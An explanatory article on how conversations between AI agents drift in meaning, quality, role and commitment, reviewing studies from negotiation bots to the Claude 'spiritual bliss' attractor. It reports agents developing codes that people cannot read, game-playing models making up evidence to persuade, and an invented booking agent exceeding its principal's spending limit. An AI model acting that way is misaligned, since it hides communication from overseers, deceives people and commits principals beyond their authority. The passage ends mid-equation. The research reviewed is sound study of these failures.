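# How Conversations Between AI Agents Drift, and How They Bind the People Represented

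## What it means for an agent's conversation to drift and to bind someone

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, by sending messages and using software tools, toward a goal someone gave it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents increasingly deal with other agents. For example, a traveller's agent asks a hotel's agent for a room, the two haggle, and one of them enters the booking. Often nobody reads the messages as they are sent. The conversation can then drift, which means it moves away from its original meaning, quality, roles or instructions. Something an agent writes can also bind its principal, who may then owe money without having seen the terms.

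### How two agents converse

A language model takes in text and produces more text. What it produces depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes, and on the text it receives. It carries no memory of its own from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement: the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers store the history. That changes who keeps the transcript, not the model's dependence on it.)

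A conversation between agents has a model at each end. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) built a typical version at the software company Salesforce for *Echoing*, which studies agents handling hotel bookings, car sales and supply purchases. Each agent starts with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the other agent never sees. The hotel customer's prompt specifies one night in a room with a king bed and Wi-Fi, sets a budget of $150, and awards a point for every dollar saved. The hotel's prompt rewards completed bookings, profit and extras. Each agent also has private tools, functions that it calls by writing a structured request. The hotel's agent can look up rooms and make a booking, and either agent can end the conversation.

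A turn begins when the other side's message arrives and the program adds it to the transcript. The model reads its system prompt and the transcript, then either calls a tool or writes a reply. If it calls a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to that agent's private record and calls the model again, up to ten times per turn in the Salesforce set-up. Once the model writes a reply, the program sends the other side only the text of that reply, without the tool results or any reasoning.

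Leaving the tools aside, one can write the process as

*m*ₜ ~ *P*_θ( · | *s*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁)

where *m*ₜ is the message at turn *t*, θ stands for the weights, *s* is the system prompt, and the sign ~ means that the model draws its message at random from the probabilities on the right. Everything the agent has to go on in this particular conversation stands to the right of the bar. So a wrong date in message 3 is part of the input to message 4, and to message 5, and to every message after that unless someone takes it out. The model has no separate record to check it against, either. Earlier messages that stand in the transcript as Claude's own, Anthropic notes, need not have come from Claude at all; a developer can write them.

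In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether early errors lead to later ones. Models looked up a number for each word they received and kept a running total, and the researchers altered the history to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. The more errors they planted, the more errors the models made at turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99) without an error. If each error makes the next one more likely, the chance of an error-free run falls faster.

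"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect in that task, but it's less clear that thinking is a general cure. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted wrong answers in geometry problems for three commercial models, one of them (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with thinking switched on, and all three got worse. Accuracy fell by 37% on average when the mistakes appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Among smaller models answering multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake reduced accuracy by 10–42% and five reduced it by 24–62%. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), some models still did worse after correctly labelling a draft as wrong, though others recovered. All these experiments used planted errors, and in the *Pigeonholing* tests the simulated user never objected. This makes the tests somewhat unlike a chat with a person, but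 they may be close to a chat with another agent.

### Drift in training and drift in conversation

Training changes a model's weights, which are θ in the formula above. If a developer rewards a model only for closing deals, training pushes the weights toward whatever closes deals. If ordinary English contributes nothing to the reward, the model may stop using it, which researchers call language drift. A fixed model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so any drift has to come from the text it reads, which is to the right of the bar in the formula.

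Starting a new session removes conversational drift, because the transcript is empty again. Nam and colleagues begin with the familiar case of a chatbot that keeps offering the same failed bug fix until the user gives up and opens a new chat, where it quickly finds a different fix. Drift from training remains after a restart, so evidence about one kind of drift is weak evidence about the other. The term "self-play", which means two copies of one model interacting, adds to the confusion because some papers use it for a training method and others only for a way of observing a fixed model.

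A fixed model does not necessarily drift further and further, either. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' next-word probabilities, turn by turn, with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the user's goal. It measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. In simulated retail and airline conversations, the gap hovered around a level instead of climbing, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 generally lowered it. For the smaller Llama 3.1 model, the estimated resting level fell from 20.4 to 17.6. This is encouraging, but GPT-4.1 was reading the same history, so the gap would not show drift if that history led both models astray together.

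### Three kinds of drift in one booking

In an invented example, a traveller tells her agent to book a room for Friday night, with free cancellation, for at most $60. The agent asks the hotel's agent for "a flexible booking". The hotel's agent offers its flex rate at $65, which lets a guest change the date but not get a refund. "Flex sounds great," replies the traveller's agent, and both agents use the word from then on. A few messages later they are only exchanging lines like "Flex it is, wonderful!" and "Wonderful, flex it is!", and neither mentions Friday. Then the traveller's agent agrees to pay $65, which is over her limit, and adds "We look forward to welcoming you", as if it represented the hotel.

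The meaning of "flexible" drifted from *refundable* to *movable* without anyone remarking on it. The messages drifted in quality, becoming repetitive and losing the date, which a booking needs. In the last line, the traveller's agent drifts in role by welcoming a guest as if it were the hotel (researchers call this echoing), and in commitment by accepting a price $5 over its limit.

These need not occur together. An agent can stay in role and write well but still overspend. Not every change is drift, either. If the agent had opened at $50 and settled at $58 for a refundable room, it would have moved well away from its first message but still done what the traveller wanted.

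### Measuring drift

The Salesforce study alone produced more than 2,500 conversations, so researchers mostly leave the reading to software. One common tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings should get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity of two lists *a* and *b*,

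cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Cosine distance is one minus this figure.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the traveller's opening request has the embedding (4, 3), a message at turn 5 has (3, 4), and a string of pleasantries at turn 12 has (−3, 4). Each has length 5. The similarity between the opening and turn 5 is (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ 25 = 0.96, a distance of 0.04. The similarity between the opening and turn 12 is (4×(−3) + 3×4) ÷ 25 = 0, a distance of 1. Plotting the distance at every turn shows how the conversation drifts from the opening request. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, tracked 20-turn debates in a similar way, first subtracting the average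 embedding for each debate topic so that differences in subject would not hide other differences.

But embeddings mostly register topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) makes this criticism about negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Embeddings also handle numbers poorly. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether 24 embedding models ranked physical measurements by how close they really are. The models got 68% of comparisons right on average, where guessing would get 50%. In the two models they examined most closely, 2.5 metres was nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3, apparently because the written forms look alike. They didn't test prices, but the models would probably not do much better with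 dollars. In the hotel example, a distance curve would probably catch the slide into pleasantries and miss the extra $5.

The other common tool is a judge model, a second language model that reads the transcript and answers a question about it. Shekkizhar and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify whether an agent had stepped out of its role, which agent it was, and at which message. Human reviewers agreed with its yes-or-no verdict on 91.1% of 150 conversations. But when four different models judged the same sample, the share of conversations they flagged ranged from 28.0% to 46.2%. It therefore seems fairly safe to compare two agents using the same judge, but much less safe to rely on an absolute rate of misbehaviour.

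Judges also respond to things unrelated to the question. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes position bias, which is favoring an answer because of its place in the order, and self-preference, which is favoring the judge's own output. Better models reduce these faults without removing them. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in their panel, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of two answers. Polling one judge several times barely helps because it tends to repeat its errors. With a small Qwen3 judge, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

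For the price, at least, a better test is to compare the number in the booking record with the limit in the instructions.

### How a line of chat can bind someone

"Agreed, $65" is only text until somebody acts on it. In the Salesforce simulation, the hotel's agent has a tool called make_booking, which takes a room, a number of nights and the "negotiated and confirmed" price per night. Once the customer's agent agrees to a price, the hotel's agent copies it from the chat into the tool call, which creates the booking. The tool accepts any price from 0 to 10,000 and has no field for proof that the customer allowed it. A real hotel would then hold the room, perhaps turn other guests away, and expect payment. The message has become a commitment, meaning a statement that others may rely on or that the law may enforce against the customer.

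Whether she has to pay depends largely on the agent's authority, its power to bind a principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of American law, distinguishes two kinds. Actual authority rests on what the principal conveyed to the agent, and here it covers spending only up to $60. Apparent authority rests on what the principal led the other party to believe, so the agent's own assurance that it may spend $65 is not enough. According to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, apparent authority "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The *Restatement* addresses one person acting for another, and how far its rules apply to software is a separate legal question.

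A mandate records which items the principal has allowed the agent to buy, up to what price, and until when. Online payments have mostly worked without mandates because, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* website, payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy". The protocol's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, adds signed mandates. On a screen that no language model controls, the user approves either one exact purchase or, if she won't be there, a set of limits for the agent to buy within. The merchant then uses deterministic code to check the purchase against those limits. A $60 limit in the mandate would block the $65 booking, whatever the two agents wrote to each other. The mandate would catch the lost refund only if it also required free cancellation.

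### Why a person usually corrects drift and another agent may not

People in conversation keep checking, mostly without noticing, that they understand each other well enough for their purpose. *Is That Clear?* (2026) uses the standard term for this, conversational grounding. Asking "refundable, you mean?" is a form of grounding, and it would have stopped the drift in the hotel example at the second message.

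In conversations between people and chatbots, the people do most of the work of clearing up misunderstandings. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from two chatbot services and found that 18% of the human turns repaired a misunderstanding, compared with 3% when the assistant was secretly another person. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. The chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if their previous message had also done so. If a second model replaces the user, most of this repair may disappear. This is an inference, because the logs contain no conversations between agents, and they come from older models. But newer models don't clearly behave differently. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a set of office tasks, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 did worst where they needed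 to ask the user for missing information, and they usually failed by sticking to a first guess.

Human partners don't reliably catch errors. They miss bugs in code and accept wrong answers, and *Is That Clear?* warns that they may be less inclined to check what comes next after answering a model's clarifying questions.

More direct evidence comes from Moltbook, a public forum whose members are agents. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared it with similar communities on Reddit and counted how often a comment's author came back after someone challenged it. The rate was 40.9% on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. They attribute this more to the platform than to the models, because the few agents that did return often made a real correction, and in a controlled test the result depended on whether the agent saw the criticism itself. In a two-agent booking, every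 message reaches the other side, so that obstacle is gone. But the hotel's agent has instructions to maximise revenue, and nothing in them gives it a reason to ask whether the traveller really meant to pay $65.

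## Training experiments: agents rewarded for a shared task stop using ordinary language

Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups trained pairs of small neural networks that could already write passable English on a shared task, and found that their English deteriorated as their scores rose. This was language drift, and starting a new session does not undo it. Most of this work belongs to the field of emergent communication, which *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) defines as "learning to communicate by interacting with other agents" to solve collaborative tasks. The field's standard test is the referential game, in which a speaker sees a picture and sends a message, and a listener uses the message to pick out that picture from several.

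These networks were tiny by today's standards, and the results are old. But the researchers usually knew what each message should have meant, which is rarely true of a live conversation between agents.

### Nothing in the reward protects English

Suppose a speaker and a listener both earn a reward *R* when the listener does the right thing. Training looks for the weights that make the average reward as high as possible:

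*J*(θ, φ) = E[*R*]

Here θ stands for the speaker's weights, φ for the listener's, and E for the average over many rounds. A common way to improve the speaker is the policy gradient, which estimates from the speaker's own attempts how to change its weights:

∇_θ *J* = E[(*R* − *R̄*) ∇_θ log π_θ(*m* | *o*)]

π_θ(*m* | *o*) is the probability that the speaker sends message *m* after seeing *o*, and *R̄* is the average reward so far. In each round, the speaker draws a message at random from its probabilities and the listener acts on it. If the result beats the average, the update makes that message more likely next time. If the result falls short, the message becomes less likely. Meanwhile the listener's own update makes the right action more likely, given whatever message arrived.

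Neither agent's training update depends on whether the messages are in English. The partner only has to be able to decode a message, and it is learning to decode whatever it receives.

### Two words that swap meanings

In an invented game, a traveller is equally likely to want either of two hotel rates. One lets her get a refund and the other lets her move the date. Her agent sees which one she wants and sends a single word, "refundable" or "movable". The hotel's agent sees only that word and picks a rate. Both agents score 1 for the right rate and 0 for the wrong one.

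Let *p* be the probability that her agent uses a word in its ordinary sense, and *q* the probability that the hotel's agent takes it in its ordinary sense. They succeed if both follow English or if both reverse it, so

E[*R*] = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The score is perfect when *p* and *q* are both 1, as in English, and also when both are 0 and the two words swap meanings.

The slope of the score is 2*q* − 1 with respect to *p* and 2*p* − 1 with respect to *q*, so each agent moves toward whatever the other one mostly does. Suppose the traveller's agent starts with a weak grasp of the words (*p* = 0.6) and the hotel's agent has them mostly backwards (*q* = 0.2). If every update moves each probability by half its slope, training goes like this:

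| Updates | *p* | *q* | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

After three updates every booking is right, but both words mean the opposite of what the traveller thinks. If she took over from her agent and typed "refundable" herself, she would get the wrong rate every time.

A pair that started with perfect English would keep it, because both slopes would favour it. The swap can happen only if the pair starts with imperfect English, as small networks often do because they have learned some words poorly. A larger vocabulary also makes drift easier. If a listener has learned that "child" and "punk" both mean a child, the speaker can gradually replace one word with the other without losing any points.

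### What a penalty for leaving the original model does

The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward:

*J* = E[*R*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π₀ is the model as it was before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, here the average of log(π(*m* | *o*) ÷ π₀(*m* | *o*)) over the messages that the trained model sends. A message that the original model would almost never have written costs a lot. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the same formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat models on people's preferences.

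If the listener doesn't change, the speaker's best policy has a simple form:

π*(*m* | *o*) ∝ π₀(*m* | *o*) · exp(*R*(*m*) ÷ β)

where *R*(*m*) is the average reward that message *m* earns. Two messages that earn the same reward keep their original odds. Say the original speaker used "refundable" for a refundable rate 95% of the time and "movable" 5% of the time. If the listener understands both words equally well, the odds stay at 19 to 1, so the penalty stops the kind of drift that gains nothing.

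If the listener has the words backwards, only "movable" earns the point, and how often the speaker uses it depends on β. At β = 1, the speaker still uses the correct English word about 7 times as often as "movable", so most bookings fail. At β = 0.1, it uses "movable" more than 1,000 times as often as the correct word. The two words are equally likely at a β of about 0.34, but a developer cannot know that value in advance.

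The penalty applies to the speaker's text and doesn't limit what the listener reads into it. It also adds up word by word, so changing one word in a fifty-word message may increase the penalty very little, even if the change is from "refundable" to "non-refundable".

### The negotiation bots of 2017

The best-known case comes from Facebook's AI laboratory. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for each item, and the items together were worth 10 points to each person. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to imitate these conversations, then used reinforcement learning to make it a better negotiator.

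During that second stage, only one of the two agents learned. The researchers used a frozen copy of the imitation model as the other because updating both "led to divergence from human language". They also added one round of imitating human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

The paper describes the divergence as a training fault, which the researchers fixed by freezing one side. Press reports that summer turned it into a story about Facebook shutting down bots that had invented a secret language, but nothing in the reward favoured secrecy. When the researchers read the new sentences their imitation model produced, nearly all were fluent English.

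The fix mostly worked. Reinforcement learning raised the model's perplexity on human messages only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that a model is choosing among at each step. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points against the frozen model, which averaged 4.2.

A version of the agent that also simulated the rest of the conversation before each reply scored 8.3 to 4.2 against the frozen model but only 4.6 to 4.2 against people. Its conversations with people ended in a deal 57.2% of the time, compared with 76.5% for an agent trained only by imitation. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the frozen model but made people walk away. Freezing the partner kept the agent's language from drifting, but it also taught the agent habits that suited that partner.

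The same version did drift in one way, opening some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. In the human conversations those words usually came near the end, so the agent had probably learned that they help an offer go through. In a real purchase, the other side would rely on the word "Deal".

### Translating through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a game in which they could measure drift directly. The first agent translated a French picture caption into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence. This reward did not measure the quality of the English, but the researchers had correct English captions to compare it with.

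The researchers scored both translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The agents had learned to translate using TED talks, so captions were new to them.

| Training on captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
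| Both, with a language-model score | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language-model and image scores | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With no constraint, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by more than half. A description of an old man looking at a table became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table", and the second agent still produced the German for an old man. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 captions whose reference had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. Messages also grew longer because the first agent had no incentive to stop, so the researchers had to cap their length.

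The language-model score in the fourth row rewards messages that look like probable English. It restored most of the grammar but not all of the meaning. In the caption about the old man, the agent left out the colour of his jacket. The image score rewards English that matches the picture, as judged by a separate model that pairs images with captions. Lee and colleagues call this grounding, which differs from conversational grounding. With both scores, the agent again described the jacket as black and no longer used "punk" for "child". With the image score alone, the English improved little, reaching only 14.20.

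Agents trained with the language-model score alone wrote messages that were slightly more probable as English than those of agents trained with both scores, but further from the correct captions. A monitor that only checks whether agents' messages read like normal English would have rated the worse system higher.

In this game, the constraints that kept the English readable also improved the German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the search to more stable ways of communicating.

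### Fluent, true and still misunderstood

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) identifies three types of drift. Structural drift damages grammar, as in "table table table". Semantic drift changes what words stand for, as when one of the trained speakers used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift can't be seen in the text, because the message is fluent and true but the trained listener takes it to mean something that a person would not.

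Their game used pairs of cartoon scenes. A speaker described one of the two, and a listener picked it out. The researchers trained each speaker together with a listener and then gave its messages to people, collecting 400 human answers per speaker. On the harder pairs, the shares of correct picks were:

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a code from scratch | 98% | 50% |
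| Wrote captions, no training on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Caption writer trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Chose among a frozen caption writer's sentences | 83% | 86% |

Guessing between two pictures gives 50%, so the code that worked best for the machines was useless to people. The KL penalty improved the grammar considerably. A separate language model assigned the average message a log probability of −442 without the penalty and −11.75 with it, close to the −8.63 of the caption writer that had never played the game. People still understood the penalised speaker less often than that caption writer.

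The speaker in the last row used reranking. A frozen caption writer proposed 20 sentences, and training changed only which one the speaker sent, so the reward could not damage the caption writer's grammar. Reranking works only if at least one of the 20 sentences suits the situation, and Lazaridou and colleagues expected poor results from general-purpose models whose suggestions may not fit.

Pragmatic drift can occur even when the sentences are perfect. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, people picked the right picture slightly more often than the trained listener, 92% to 88%. When training could also adjust how both agents processed images, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both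 pictures, so a person could only guess. The listener still picked the right one, perhaps because the agents had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for something about the pixels.

### Mixing practice with human examples

Self-play (here, two agents training on each other) makes agents' English worse and human examples restore it, so researchers also studied how to combine them. In *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) examined which should come first. Some earlier researchers had let agents invent a language, planning to translate it into English later. Lowe and colleagues found it better to use all the human examples before starting self-play.

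The researchers explain this with a game of ten objects and ten words. Agents that started with self-play found a code that worked. When the researchers then taught them the correct words for some of the objects, the corrections conflicted with the rest of the code, and two words ended up meaning the same thing. Agents that started by learning the correct words for some objects then used self-play to fill in the missing ones.

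In a harder game with photographs and English captions, alternating between examples and self-play worked better than switching once from examples to self-play. Each round of self-play usually lowered performance in English, and the next round of examples raised it to slightly above its previous level. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped slightly, though the differences between schedules were small. Training 50 agents separately and combining them into one helped more, possibly because private habits differ from agent to agent.

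Human examples are limited, however, and may not fit the task. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a way to limit drift without more of them. They copied an agent, let the copy practise the task, and had it write a set of messages. The original then trained on those messages for a limited number of steps, and the cycle began again. The researchers hoped that a short period of imitation would pass on regular patterns more easily than odd ones. This seems to have happened, since after most cycles a language model assigned a higher probability to the original's English than to the copy's.

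In the French–English–German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English by 10.2. Lu and colleagues saw the same thing happen as Lee and colleagues did, despite using a different training method, which is reassuring. With Lu and colleagues' remedy, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English stayed at its original level. Mixing in human examples lightly let the English drift, while mixing them in heavily protected the English but left the German score 3.6 points behind.

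The cycles protected against drift only while they continued. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went back to ordinary joint training, the English score fell sharply while the task score kept rising. Rare words drifted even during the cycles.

### Language models trained together

Modern language models start with far better English than these networks had, but there is little evidence about what happens when such models train together. The most useful account is a short list of failures in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025). Sarkar, Liu and Xia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a version of *Among Us* in which four crewmates discuss what they have seen and vote to eject a hidden imposter.

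When the KL penalty was too weak, every model the researchers trained with reinforcement learning stopped using English after a few rounds of training and filled the discussions with random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). These models also stopped improving at the game, so the gibberish was not an efficient code. The penalty worked once the researchers tuned it carefully.

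In another failure, when all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes settled on sending blank lines and voting out anyone who spoke, since only the imposter did. This won almost every game at first, but it would have failed against an imposter who knew to stay silent. Sarkar and colleagues fixed it as Lewis and colleagues had, by freezing one crewmate so that the others couldn't rely on a private convention.

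In a third failure, the tokens that models used to choose moves started appearing in their conversation. Training the models to predict what they would see next in the game reduced this. Crewmates trained with all the fixes, and rewarded for messages that helped others identify the imposter, won twice as often as those trained with plain reinforcement learning. Their messages were readable, but they sometimes made up evidence against the actual imposter because it persuaded the others. The fixes for language drift don't address this.

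Later work changes what agents are rewarded for. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) has one model play every member of a team, and rewards the parts of a message that share useful information or ask a good question. It also penalises the model for diverging from a reference model, and retrains it on the original model's answers to general prompts. This training should discourage private codes, because an evaluator has to recognise a question before it can reward one, although the stated purpose of the penalty is to preserve general abilities.

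Messages can also get shorter without departing from ordinary language. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models trained on simulated picture games that penalized longer messages became more efficient when they later played repeated rounds with people. Human players shorten their descriptions in the same way once a partner knows what they mean.

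There is more evidence about the reasoning that a single model writes for itself. Nobody else has to understand this text, so its wording is even less tied to reward than that of a message. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models rewarded only for correct final answers. They proved that this training sets no upper limit on how far a model can move from human language, while training on example solutions does set one.

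The researchers then trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and asked other models to guess each answer from part of the reasoning. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow when they were trained on answers alone than when they were trained on examples. Qwen showed almost no difference, apparently because it could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Drift may therefore depend on whether a model has to learn something new. Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so models from one run had more trouble reading reasoning from another run.

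Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on drift puts a limit on the reward. This may count against every remedy so far, but the proof has two limitations. Its measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Because people sometimes get answers wrong, a model that approached certainty about the right answer would count as drifting without limit, even if its reasoning read well. The proof also concerns the best reward that any model could reach, and real training usually stops well short of that. In the translation game, constraints on the English improved the German. But Sullivan and Koller also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model that mixed English with Chinese, where penalising the mixture made the reasoning easier to read and the results worse.

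### Private codes without any training

Agents can stop using ordinary English without any change to their weights. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that could read images produced more compact variants of ordinary language when the researchers asked for them. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) got much stranger results without asking for a new language. One agent could see an alien patient's symptoms, another had the treatment manual, and every character they sent used up time. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds with GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

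The agents kept to English when they had 2,000 characters per round. When they had 150, plus a separate channel for discussing the last round that didn't count toward the limit, they developed codes that people couldn't read. The average perplexity of their messages under an older English language model rose from about 320 to 1,700. Without the discussion channel, the agents didn't settle on a new language. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, didn't invent one even with the channel. Weaker models could still learn an existing code by watching others use it.

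These codes existed only in the transcript, so deleting it would remove them. They also came from an explicit limit on length, which the traveller's agent and the hotel's agent do not face when they exchange ordinary messages. Still, the result gives us less reason to assume that a model with excellent English will keep using it.

### How far the small games carry over

The small games are good evidence about what causes the drift, because researchers started from the same networks, changed one part of the training, and repeated the runs. The English got worse when both agents learned from reward, but not when the speaker was frozen or suitably constrained. Different laboratories found this in bargaining, translation and picture games.

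These experiments provide much less evidence about how quickly a large model would drift, or whether it would drift at all. Most of the games involved a single short message with no reply. The networks also started with a weak grasp of English, and the two-word game suggests that the starting level matters a great deal. A large model starts closer to *p* = *q* = 1, but the *GlossoGen* results suggest that it is also better at inventing codes, so greater ability could either reduce or increase drift. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that interacting models might come to share distinctions that their readable messages only partly show.

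In most of the games, the two agents also trained together and were rewarded for the same outcome. The 2017 negotiation bots were an exception, since each was rewarded for its own points. Their English still drifted when both sides learned, so the researchers let only one side learn. Competing goals alone may therefore not prevent drift. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent also have competing goals, but they usually come from different companies, so they are unlikely to have trained together. A private code is useless with an agent that hasn't learned it, so the risk looks greater among agents that one company trains as a team. However, those agents may carry their habits into later dealings with outsiders.

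The shared score can keep rising while the agents drift from ordinary language, so a listener that took no part in the training gives a better warning. Lazaridou and colleagues used a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. When the speaker was trained on reward without a penalty, the listener trained alongside it was right 82% of the time, the frozen listener 63%, and people 62%. With the KL penalty, the frozen listener reached 77% but people only 69%, so even an independent model's accuracy can overstate how clear the messages are to people.

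## Open-ended conversations between fixed models: topics and styles converge

Even without further training, two models that talk freely for long enough tend to settle into the same few topics and styles. Researchers call these attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system ends up in from many starting points.

### The "spiritual bliss" attractor

The best-known attractor is Claude Opus 4's, which Anthropic described in May 2025 in the model's system card (a developer's report on a new model and its tests). Researchers connected two copies of the model, gave them loose prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and collected 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

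In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space representing silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In *Claude Finds God*, an Asterisk interview with two Anthropic researchers, one recalls spending a night reading an early batch of conversations and finding the same sequence in basically all of them.

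When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the mystical phase. That phase may therefore depend on making two models continue after they have run out of things to say.

Anthropic also ran automated tests in which Opus 4 had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns. In one test, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Opus 4 began by planning darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing and ended by writing short verses about a gateless gate.

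### Later Claude models end up somewhere else

In April 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of several Claude models in the same kind of test, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations for Sonnet 4 but in fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

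The later models still got stuck. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of its conversations, and Opus 4.6 in 57%. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to finish. In one of them, the two copies wrote a sonnet together and then spent several turns saying goodbye. After one copy promised to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanked it, and a turtle emoji followed.

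In some conversations, the models began with a small task they had invented but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic links this aimlessness to the lack of any outside objective.

The set-up was the same for every model, so the differences in how the conversations ended must come largely from the models and their training. Today's agents won't necessarily talk about cosmic unity, though they may well have some other attractor. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes no section on such conversations.

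### Amplification and self-conditioning

Anthropic did not intentionally train Opus 4 to behave this way. When its researchers showed Opus 4 the transcripts and asked for an interpretation, the model responded with wonder and said such conversations should continue. The response explains little about the behavior, since the same tendencies that produced the transcripts could also have produced the praise for them.

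One proposed explanation is that the two models amplify each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post from June 2025, compares the conversations to having an AI copy a picture over and over, which usually ends in a grotesque caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the idea, each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tone, and the small increases add up.

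A simple equation shows how this could work:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *a* + *r* · *w*ₜ

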